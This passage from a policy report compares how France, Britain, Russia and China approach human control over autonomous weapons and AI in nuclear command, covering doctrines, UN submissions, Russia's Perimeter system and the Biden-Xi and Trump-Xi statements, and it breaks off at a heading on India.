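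France's National Strategic Review of July 2025, excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), makes nuclear use the sole responsibility of a president "elected by direct universal suffrage". The President also decides which interests are vital enough to defend with nuclear weapons, and the government keeps the answer vague so that no attacker can calculate how far it is safe to go. When France offered European partners a dialogue on its deterrent in 2025, it ruled out sharing the decision. The word "sovereign" in the joint paper is consistent with that position.

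The review's nuclear chapter does not mention AI. French officials can argue that it does not need to, because French doctrine reserves every judgement to the President and so leaves no decision to a machine. That argument addresses who decides, as the British word "political" does, but leaves the quality of the President's information to the joint paper. France also keeps its forces at higher readiness than Britain does. The review describes French crews as permanently ready, while British submarines need several days' notice to fire.

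On 2 March 2026, President Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing figures on its arsenal. This did not contradict the wording of the joint paper, which promised transparency about policy, doctrine and budgets but not about warhead numbers. Britain said in its 2025 draft report that it would continue to publish an overall limit of 260 warheads.

Both governments voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025. France could raise the subject in a smaller group, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In its closing statement to the 2026 conference, France reported that the five had committed to a dialogue on reducing strategic risks and that it would chair their joint process from the summer.

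### The British conventional standard and the House of Lords

The British standard for conventional weapons, "context-appropriate human involvement", also dates from June 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement accompanying the strategy. A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, spent most of 2023 examining whether this standard was enough.

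The campaign group Drone Wars, in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), thought the committee's members came entirely from the political and security establishment and called its conclusions hardly radical. The committee's report of 1 December 2023 nevertheless made several requests that ministers did not want to grant. It asked for an official definition of fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by themselves once someone has switched them on. It also asked for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, above all in selecting and attacking targets. The UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* records that the committee also asked ministers to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command.

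Ministers rejected the committee's definition in February 2024, in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). Their main argument was that people in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever it describes, and that Britain could not risk this while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also objected that the definition was based on what a system could do and left out the controls placed on it, so a ban using it might cover a weapon that its operators never allowed to act alone.

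The objection about controls is reasonable, but it is more an argument against a badly drafted ban than against a definition. The tactical reason is weaker, because the Pentagon has had almost the same definition since 2012, and it has not kept the United States from developing such weapons or resisting a treaty. In the same reply, Britain says it opposes autonomous weapons that would operate without meaningful human control, but without a definition nobody can say exactly what it has renounced.

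Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the US government avoids. The British government accepts it but says that such control is "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which may occur at any point in a weapon's life. This involvement includes testing, training and rules of engagement before an attack, setting the weapon's limits and monitoring it during the attack, and investigations afterwards, although an investigation can only improve later attacks. The government's examples resemble the American ones. Fast air defence or a fight at sea may justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. Like the American standard, the British one does not require a person to approve each attack.

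Ministers defend this flexibility by citing the laws of war, which regulate the effects of weapons whatever technology they use. They argue that existing law already forbids the use of any weapon that cannot be used lawfully, and that new rules would mostly constrain the states that obey them. In their reply, they also warn that adversaries will use legal instruments to hold back Britain's research while pursuing unsafe systems themselves. The argument from existing law depends heavily on the legal reviews that each state conducts of its own weapons, largely in secret. When the committee asked ministers to demonstrate to Parliament that these reviews could cope with weapons that go on learning after deployment, they answered that the process would need to adapt and that a material change to a weapon would call for a new review.

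The government's reply neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition on AI in nuclear command. It repeated its June 2022 sentence, which assumes that Britain may use AI in its strategic systems. In the Lords debate that followed, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said that the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024). That advice required less of ministers than any other part of the report.

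The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for the armed forces to use more AI and uncrewed systems, and for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors with weapons by 2027. Ministers appear to have kept the 2022 standard, but it will be harder to apply. A crew may then attack a target proposed by software elsewhere, and the government could count the people who tested that software as part of the human involvement.

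### The French distinction

France has distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from those with partial autonomy, a line Britain declined to draw. The French government had already renounced the fully autonomous kind when its defence ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), which advises the armed forces minister, set out the distinction in detail in April 2021. The committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) separates fully autonomous lethal weapons systems (SALA) from lethal weapons systems that incorporate some autonomy (SALIA).

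A SALA, or autonomous lethal weapon system, can change its own operating rules beyond the limits first set for it and can compute a decision to act without commanders assessing the situation. A SALIA, a lethal weapon system that integrates autonomy, may also identify, classify and engage targets by itself. But a commander must first assess the situation and assign it the task, within limits of time and space, and the system must have safeguards that stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it. The committee rejected the use, manufacture and export of SALAs and accepted SALIAs under conditions.

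The American directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if the weapon, rather than an operator, selects the target. The French distinction depends on whether the weapon can act outside the framework its commander set. The Harpy drone is autonomous under the American definition, but France would probably classify it as a SALIA rather than a fully autonomous weapon, because its operators assign the area it searches. That classification would also require adequate safeguards. The French government can therefore truthfully reject "fully autonomous weapons" and still buy a weapon that selects and strikes targets unaided.

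The committee gave constitutional as well as moral reasons for the ban. It argued that a weapon that rewrote its own rules would break the chain of command and so infringe the constitutional principle that the state must have free use of its armed forces. Such a weapon also could not be guaranteed to comply with the laws of war, and it would offend the honour and dignity of French soldiers. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reported that the armed forces ministry promised to study the opinion and condemned any wish to develop, use or export such weapons.

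France gave up little by banning fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA). A July 2020 report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had already found that the forces saw no operational interest in them, since every weapon had to fit into a chain of command. The ban could restrict France more in future, because software agents that receive a goal and revise their own plans come closer to the SALA definition than anything France was likely to field in 2021.

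The conditions on SALIAs restrain the forces more in practice, if the forces follow them. Commanders should set an objective, limits and rules of engagement for every mission. They must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation, and one machine must not give another a task that exceeds the original limits. The committee was less strict about supervision, recommending emergency shutdown only where appropriate, and it asked the ministry to define when a weapon may learn during a mission.

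It accepted these weapons because it expected them to react faster, strike more precisely, get through strong defences and keep soldiers out of danger. It weighed these benefits against the risks that responsibility would blur, that conflicts would escalate, and that commanders would overuse the weapons once their own troops were no longer exposed. It also wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that France could defeat enemy SALAs without fielding its own.

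The 2021 opinion left out decision support, on the ground that software that only advises is not a weapon. The committee addressed it in a later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. One of its examples is DeMAIA, which monitors the camera feeds of a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red box around people or equipment up to three kilometres away, leaving the crew to decide what to do. But the opinion's list of possible uses also includes helping with targeting "or even targeting" itself, and helping with combat decisions or making them.

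For such uses the committee proposed a rule close to the British one. Human decision should depend on the context and be subject to the commander's assessment of the situation, and commanders should be able to raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances change. The committee also recommended that soldiers learn to recognise when an AI system is failing and keep practising how to fight without one.

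## Russian policy

Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons that use AI. It argues that the existing laws of war are enough to regulate these weapons and that each state should decide how to exercise control. Russia made its own promise on human control of nuclear weapons only in March 2026, nearly four years after Britain did. It also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for passing on a launch order if an attack has destroyed the leadership, and this system is hard to reconcile with part of that promise.

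The fullest account of Russia's policy on AI in conventional weapons is its reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI. Russia must have replied between 24 December 2024, when the Assembly adopted the resolution, and 5 June 2025, when the United Nations published the Secretary-General's summary of the replies, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The English version of Russia's reply is headed "Unofficial translation" and differs from the Russian text in important places.

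### Why Russia wants no new rules

In its reply, Russia sees no "convincing reasons" to impose new restrictions on weapons that use AI or to adapt the law to them. It argues that the laws of war already apply to these weapons in full, and that states could address concerns about them by faithfully obeying those laws. In a June 2026 working paper, Russia adds that the legal limits on warfare apply to humans rather than machines (Russian Federation, 2026). On this view, a commander who orders an attack has the same duties whatever technology carries it out.

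Russia also argues that automation helps armies to obey the law. It says weapons that use AI can strike military targets more accurately and avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by his "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Russia's list of sources of error thus includes a soldier's conscience, which campaigners for human control usually treat as a safeguard because a soldier may refuse to fire on civilians.

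Russia wants states to agree on a vocabulary before any talks on limits. In its reply, it says an acceptable definition of weapons with AI must cover present and future weapons, make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and not hinder technical progress. The definition must also not describe the weapons by their functions alone. This last condition would rule out the most common starting point for a treaty, because the American directive and the Red Cross both define autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting and attacking targets. Russia also insists on consensus, which gives it a veto over any definition, and it has blocked the word "negotiate" in the Geneva talks.

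Russia also objects to the idea of "responsible" military AI, which gave the REAIM summits their name. In the June paper, it asks who would judge whether a state's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria. It suspects a group of leading countries of writing standards that would hold back others but not themselves. The Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* describes Russia's leaders as seeing themselves in a technological contest with the other great powers for survival, which helps explain the suspicion.

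The question is fair, because the United States has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the United Kingdom will not define autonomous weapons. But Russia's own approach raises the same question, because it leaves each state to judge itself.

The main legal check is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. In the June paper, Russia points out that the article does not prescribe a review method or require states to share the results. Russia says it conducts these reviews under its own national procedures, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*.

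Outsiders therefore have to judge mainly by conduct. In its reply, Russia says its forces strictly observe the laws of war. But in May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones around Kherson, in southern Ukraine. The drones' operators could see their victims on camera. The finding undercuts Russia's claim and also shows that having a human in the loop does not by itself make an attack lawful.

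### What Russia counts as control

The Defence Ministry's own policy on weapons that use AI dates from 2022. Its title translates as a concept of the armed forces' activities in developing and using weapons systems with AI technologies, and appears in the Russian text of Russia's reply under UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*. The title covers more than autonomous weapons, since a weapon can use AI and still need a person to fire it.

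Russia cites the concept in one sentence, right after describing how manuals and training teach soldiers the laws of war. It evidently wants the concept to count as evidence of compliance, but it does not describe the contents or say whether the concept binds commanders as the American directive does. The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy treats the concept as one of two key documents that apply Russia's view at home.

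In the reply itself, Russia calls human control over the operation of these weapons "an important constraint" and wants a way to change what a weapon is doing or switch it off. It says a human operator "or the upper-level control system" must have the power to do this. That system could be a command post staffed by officers, but the wording would also allow a computer to supervise the weapon.

Russia then lists eight means of control. Five of them apply before the weapon fights or to its manufacture and disposal:

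- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- testing it in realistic conditions;
- allowing only trained people to operate it;
- controlling the production of its parts and of the finished weapon;
- controlling the weeding out and disposal of defective items, which the English version obscures by translating *razbrakovka* as "presorting".

Two more of Russia's eight control measures set limits in advance, one on the types of target and the other on the duration, area and scale of use. Only one of the eight, "timely intervention and deactivation", requires anyone to act during the attack. Russia does not specify how many of the measures a weapon needs.

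The language explains part of this, because English uses "control" for two different Russian words. The reply's term for human control uses *kontrol*, which often means checking or supervision, while its term for direct control uses *upravlenie*, which means steering or command. In the Russian text, human *kontrol* need not rest exclusively on direct *upravlenie*. The English version is looser and allows control "by means other than direct control", which sounds more contradictory than the original.

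Russia assigns responsibility to the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use. That official must understand how the weapon works, decide whether using it makes sense and plan how to use it. France similarly requires a commander to assess the situation before assigning a task. Like the American, British and French standards, the Russian one does not require a person to approve each attack.

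Russia nevertheless rejects the terms other states use for these ideas. It considers it "inappropriate" to bring into the discussion "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", or "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". In an earlier reply on autonomous weapons, under resolution 78/241, Russia rejected only "meaningful human control" and the "form and degree of human involvement".

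The reason it gives is often misreported. The Arms Control Association attributes the objection to the lack of a clear definition in international law. The Russian text goes further and describes these categories as having, on the whole, nothing to do with law ("не имеют в целом отношения к праву"). Diplomats could supply a missing definition, but that would not resolve an objection that the terms have no place in law.

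Russia rejects reliability as a concept for discussion but lists "increased reliability" first among its own means of control. The Russian text uses the same noun, *nadyozhnost*, in both places. Russia presumably accepts reliability as a goal for its engineers but not as a standard by which foreigners could judge its weapons. It repeated the objection in June 2026, this time to "reliability, explainability and traceability".

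The June paper includes the same means of control, but it no longer describes human control as a constraint and does not repeat the separate requirement for a way to intervene. Russia has not withdrawn either point, since it refers readers to its earlier reply for its principles.

### The promise of March 2026

Russia made its promise on nuclear weapons in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. It did not discuss them in its reply to the resolution. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) dates the advance version of the report to 2 March.

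Two English translations of the key passage are in circulation. In one, which the Arms Control Association labels an unofficial machine translation, Russia ensures that people's involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". In the other, which appears without a source in *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment". One version refers to "strict oversight" by the highest military and political leadership, and the other to "strict control". Both phrases probably translate *kontrol*. The general meaning is clear, but the exact English wording is too uncertain to support an argument that depends on it.

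The commentary reports no known earlier Russian statement of this kind. Russia presents the promise as nothing new, calling its approach an "absolute constant" amid technological progress. The passage does not mention AI. Just before it, Russia notes that its military doctrine and nuclear deterrence policy both reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President.

Russia's promise applies to "the field of nuclear weapons," which is broader than the launch decision and could include Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone. The word "decisive" is weaker, because a person can have the decisive role at the end of a process that machines have otherwise run. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use when the President has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, and the promise sets no rule for how software may produce that information. In its reply on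 military AI, Russia lists prioritizing AI for gathering and processing information for military decisions as a way to reduce risk. If Russia applied the same reasoning to its nuclear forces, it would use AI first in warning and assessment.

Russia also uses the report to answer critics who ask whether its stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus breaks the NPT's ban on transferring them. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia replies that control over its weapons is centralised at all times and that it hands control to nobody, although statements by the Belarusian president have been in some tension with this. Russia's position on human control therefore also rules out sharing control with an ally.

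Outsiders will find the promise hard to check. Russia argues in the report that more transparency can increase nuclear risks rather than reduce them. It does commit to maintaining some older measures, including communication lines and notifications. Advance notice of missile launches makes a warning system less likely to mistake a test for an attack. The commentary expressed hope that the promise would make agreement on human control possible at the conference, but Russia raised an objection there.

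### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, went on duty in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes and leave the surviving Soviet forces without orders. The system's central component is a command rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. In flight, the rocket broadcasts launch orders to the remaining missiles, including any that have lost their normal communication links. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket sent such an order to a long-range missile, which then launched.

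The most detailed account of the launch conditions comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system. By his description, it operates in this order:

1. In a crisis, the senior leadership switches the system on. In peacetime it stays dormant.
2. Sensors that measure light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on home territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks its links to the General Staff, the military high command. If the links work, it leaves the decision to the people there.
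4. If the links are dead, authority to launch the command rockets passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.

In Yarynich's account of Perimeter, people act at the beginning and at the end, and fixed rules connect the two steps. No public evidence shows that Perimeter uses machine learning, so the system counts as AI only under definitions that include rule-based programs.

The evidence is thin and most of it is old. Bruce Blair, an American scholar and former missile launch officer, brought the system to wide attention in the *New York Times* in 1993, and David Hoffman described it in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing heavily on Yarynich. Other insiders contradicted Yarynich on the crew's role. When American researchers interviewed Soviet veterans in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that sensors could trigger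 automatically. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, recalled that his colleagues had considered an automatic trigger and dropped it. Yarynich's account is the most detailed and better supported, but all three men were describing a Soviet design from memory.

Russian officials have confirmed little about Perimeter beyond its existence. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and that engineers had improved it. Neither explained whether a crew must still act. Both had a reason to make the system sound formidable, because it deters an attack only if enemies believe it works.

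Yarynich thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely because a president who trusts it need not fire on the first warning. If the warning is true and he is killed, retaliation will still follow. During a false Soviet warning in 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that no missiles were coming. Perimeter's sensors detect explosions rather than launches, which makes a false warning of that kind less likely. The argument is good but limited, because Russia has kept the option of firing while enemy missiles are still in flight.

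If Yarynich was right and the crew is still there, Perimeter is consistent with a promise that humans play a decisive role, because nothing would launch unless leaders had switched the system on and the crew then acted. The second half of the promise, strict control by the highest leadership, is harder to reconcile with a system meant for use when those leaders are dead or cut off. Russian officials could reply that the leadership decides whether to switch it on. Britain relies on a similar argument for the sealed letters its submarines carry, but a British commander has to judge the situation himself and controls only one submarine's missiles, whereas Perimeter's crew could release much of Russia's remaining arsenal.

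If Korobushin was right, the leaders who switched the system on would make the last human decision, and sensors and rules would then determine whether it launched. That would break the promise on any ordinary reading. Russia has not said publicly which of the two men's accounts fits the system it operates now.

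## Chinese policy

In April 2018 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Its clearest promise of human control over nuclear weapons is one sentence that President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on in Lima in November 2024. Xi has since met President Trump four times, but neither government has announced a renewal.

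### The five features

China defined autonomous weapons by five features in an April 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on these weapons. It repeated the features in a 2022 paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), which called weapons that have them "unacceptable". To illustrate the features, suppose an army releases a swarm of small explosive drones over a town to hunt enemy soldiers, and nobody watches the drones afterwards.

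| Feature | What China means by it | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough payload to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Probably, unless choosing the town and releasing the drones counts as part of the task |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Only if its builders left out every means of recall |
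| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if its software tries to pick out soldiers |
| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No, if its software stays fixed during the mission |

China's 2022 paper suggests a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The swarm has two or three, so the ban would not cover it, even though it kills people whom no human has selected. Under the Pentagon's directive, the swarm would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

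The third feature narrows the ban most because it concerns only whether a way to stop the weapon exists, not whether anyone is in a position to judge when to use it. A drone swarm that attacks anyone it finds, keeps inventing new tactics and cannot be stopped has all five features. If its builders add a radio command that makes the drones land, it has four, and the ban no longer applies, even if the operator never sends the command or cannot see what the drones are doing. China does not say whether the ban would apply when an enemy has jammed the radio link. In the same paper, China accepts highly autonomous weapons as long as people can suspend them.

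Armies would lose little by giving up the last two features. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that developed beyond their expectations. France's ban on fully autonomous weapons is also narrow, but it could cover a weapon that has an off switch.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow ban. China pointed to the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which outlawed lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently and left other military lasers legal. Major powers accepted it because they had to give up only one kind of weapon, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve more than a broad one that they refuse to join. One weakness in the comparison is that blinding lasers were practical weapons in 1995, when a Chinese company was marketing one, whereas no army is known to want a weapon with all five features.

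According to Lawfare, the 2018 paper called only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" to these weapons. A few days after submitting it, the Chinese delegation called for a ban on their use alone, which would leave states free to develop and produce them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) nevertheless counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. Pakistan was the only other nuclear-armed state on the list.

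### From the 2021 position paper to the 2025 white paper

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of AI to a review conference of the CCW. The paper set out general principles for all military AI, whereas China had earlier focused on defining a forbidden weapon. It called on all countries, especially major powers, to develop the technology prudently and responsibly. It also called for the relevant weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time.

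The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* objected that the paper did not restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. This is correct, because a weapon that people can halt may still choose its own targets. The article also said that the United States had no rules on such weapons, which was an overstatement because Directive 3000.09 had required senior review since 2012.

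China's current wording is in the military AI section of *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that its State Council Information Office published on 27 November 2025. The government says that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that it wants to ensure that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

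The official English version is slightly weaker than the Chinese one. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* translates the Chinese phrase as "must remain under human control at all times", but the official English omits "at all times". Neither version specifies which weapons are "relevant" or what counts as control. The stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized actions, which suggests a concern with weapons that act outside their orders. A weapon that selected its own targets as its commander intended would not obviously break the rule.

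The section on military AI also omits the 2021 demand that people be able to halt a weapon at any time, but China has not withdrawn that demand. It cites the 2021 paper with approval in both the white paper and a 2025 submission to the CCW (UNODA, 2025). In the submission, China also says that military AI should comply with the laws of war and that states should try to minimize collateral casualties.

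The white paper is a statement of policy, and China has published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's directive. The government says it needs quality control and a way to respond to risks, and that it is strengthening training in military ethics. It denies taking part in any AI arms race, but says in the same sentence that China "advances its military intelligence", which probably translates the Chinese term for equipping forces with AI, not for spying. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) noted that the white paper contains no commitment to limit specific weapons.

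The government discusses nuclear weapons in a separate section, which mentions neither AI nor human control. The closest it comes is in a passage on command, where it describes a highly centralised system in which units carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces and is chaired by Xi. Like Russia and France, China emphasises who gives the order. It does not discuss what software may contribute beforehand.

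### The Lima affirmation

After promising with Britain and France in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, the United States wanted China and Russia, the other two recognised nuclear-weapon states, to do the same. Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged them to do so in May 2024. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that month and issued no joint statement. In July China suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* says the eventual agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

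Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed that it was necessary "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese record in English, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same phrase after the verb "stressed".

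The Chinese-language record, by the reporters Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, is harder to interpret because its grammar allows two readings. It can mean the same as the English text, or it can mean that the two countries should uphold the decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading would cover more, because using a weapon includes steps after the decision to use it. The first, narrower reading is safer because China's own English version adopts it.

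The two records differ more on AI in general. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and had stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese record mentions only international cooperation and AI "for good and for all". China is unlikely to have objected to the wording on military AI, which is almost the same as in its own 2021 paper. It may have preferred not to record it as a bilateral undertaking, but neither government has explained the difference.

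In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the United States and China had never made this statement before. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found little else new in the American record, which largely repeated the one from the leaders' 2023 meeting. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) judged the statement helpful because it reduced the fear that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions.

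The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the three Western governments had promised human involvement in "informing and executing" such decisions. Neither government's record defines human control, mentions a way to check it, or sets up talks on the subject. The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI.

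China could have tried on its own to extend the Lima sentence to Russia, Britain and France, because it coordinated the meetings of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from August 2024 to August 2025, from before the Lima summit until well after it. In the white paper, China says it used that role to promote communication about nuclear policies, but does not mention any such attempt. Nor does it repeat the sentence in the sections on nuclear policy and military AI, although the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the document China's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years.

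### The meetings with Trump

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the result as an economic agreement covering issues such as rare earths and fentanyl ingredients.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 raised higher hopes, because his administration was reportedly willing to talk about AI. Chatham House saw a chance to go beyond launch decisions. For example, one government could share its analysis of how a particular AI system might cause escalation, so that the other could correct its assumptions. But the two governments issued no joint statement, according to Salát's *Much Ado About Nothing*, and AsiaNews (2026) reported no concrete developments on AI. Trump said that he had discussed nuclear arms control with Xi, but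 Chinese statements did not confirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more positive. They thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks on strategic questions.

At the next summit, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Both measures could help in a nuclear crisis by letting a leader who suspects a false alarm contact the other side, but neither commits the governments to human control over decisions to use weapons. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control,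 while Trump resisted curbs.

The leaders came closest to renewing the Lima sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence comes only from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his account, which does not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would surely be a major military operation, so his version would cover it by implication, along with large conventional attacks, which the Lima sentence left out. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who started a program that then planned and launched the strikes would have been involved.

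The Chinese record does not confirm Bessent's version. In the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi says that the two countries should cooperate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is Xi's proposal about AI in general, and the report does not attribute it to Trump or mention military operations. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

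Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a declaration that day. They said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the text set no ambitious goals. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists points from the declaration that include UN reform and fuel supplies but not human control. The Lima sentence therefore remains as Biden and Xi agreed it, and neither government has withdrawn it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

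### Why China avoids the Western formula

China's first reason is its policy of no first use. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does. In the white paper, it calls this policy the most practical form of transparency and argues that nuclear-weapon states should reduce risk by giving up doctrines that allow first use. It sent the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994, and called for one again in July 2024, four months before Lima. From Beijing's point of view, the Western promise of human control settles the less important question, because a human president could keep that promise and still start a nuclear war by ordering a first strike.

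A policy of no first use should also make human control easier. A government that will only retaliate can wait until it knows that nuclear weapons have exploded, so it need not rely on a warning system. This advantage shrinks if China plans to launch sooner. The white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities that China is improving, and the Pentagon has reported for years that China is building the means to fire back after detecting incoming missiles and before they land. China could call such a launch retaliation only if the warning were correct. If software mistook something else for an attack, China would break its no-first-use pledge by accident, even though a human had ordered the launch.

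A second reason for China's caution about detailed talks is the difference in the size of the arsenals. China holds that the United States and Russia, which have the most nuclear weapons, have a "special and primary" responsibility to make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. The other nuclear-weapon states would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". This position does not rule out a promise about AI, as the Lima sentence shows, because such a promise requires no cuts. But detailed talks might lead to questions about China's smaller arsenal, whose survival depends partly on secrecy. China's argument weakens each year as its arsenal grows. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that greater openness about the arsenal had never been likely.

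China also rejects a common set of risk-reduction measures, saying in the white paper that nuclear forces and policies differ so much that there are "no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied". It says that provoking crises while asking others to reduce nuclear risk is hypocritical. The three Western governments' 2022 list of responsible practices, which includes human control, is the kind of common standard China objects to.

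China's last objection is about who writes the rules. It wants the UN to lead, and says that "discriminatory and exclusive" codes drawn up by groups of countries cannot replace universal norms. It also suspects that security arguments are used to deny developing countries access to technology. This objection could explain why China has refused to endorse the REAIM texts since 2024, after endorsing the first one in 2023. It does not explain why China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, since that resolution came from the UN.

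### The critics' reading

Critics think China benefits from being vague. Lawfare's analysis of the 2018 papers calls China's position "strategic ambiguity". China could earn credit with campaigners and developing countries by supporting a ban, and put pressure on the United States, while a narrow definition left its own armed forces unrestricted. Even an article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, calls the 2018 definition "somewhat narrow".

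China has weapons programmes that a stricter policy on autonomy could constrain. In 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. China showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025. Its published policy would not prevent it from letting such machines choose their own targets, as long as a person could call them off.

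This evidence fits the critics' reading without proving it. Diplomats wrote the papers and the armed forces run the programmes, so some of the vagueness may arise because the foreign ministry cannot commit the military to details. China is also less obstructive in the talks than Russia, because it accepts the idea of a binding treaty. It could easily answer its critics by dropping the requirement that a banned weapon have all five features. A ban on any weapon that nobody can stop would still be narrow, but it would cover weapons that an army might build.

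## India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have made many of their promises in papers for NPT conferences. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel submit no such papers, so the evidence for their policies comes from speeches, replies to UN resolutions and, in North Korea's case, domestic law. India has promised that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Pakistan supports human control as a principle. North Korea and Israel have made no promise.

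### India

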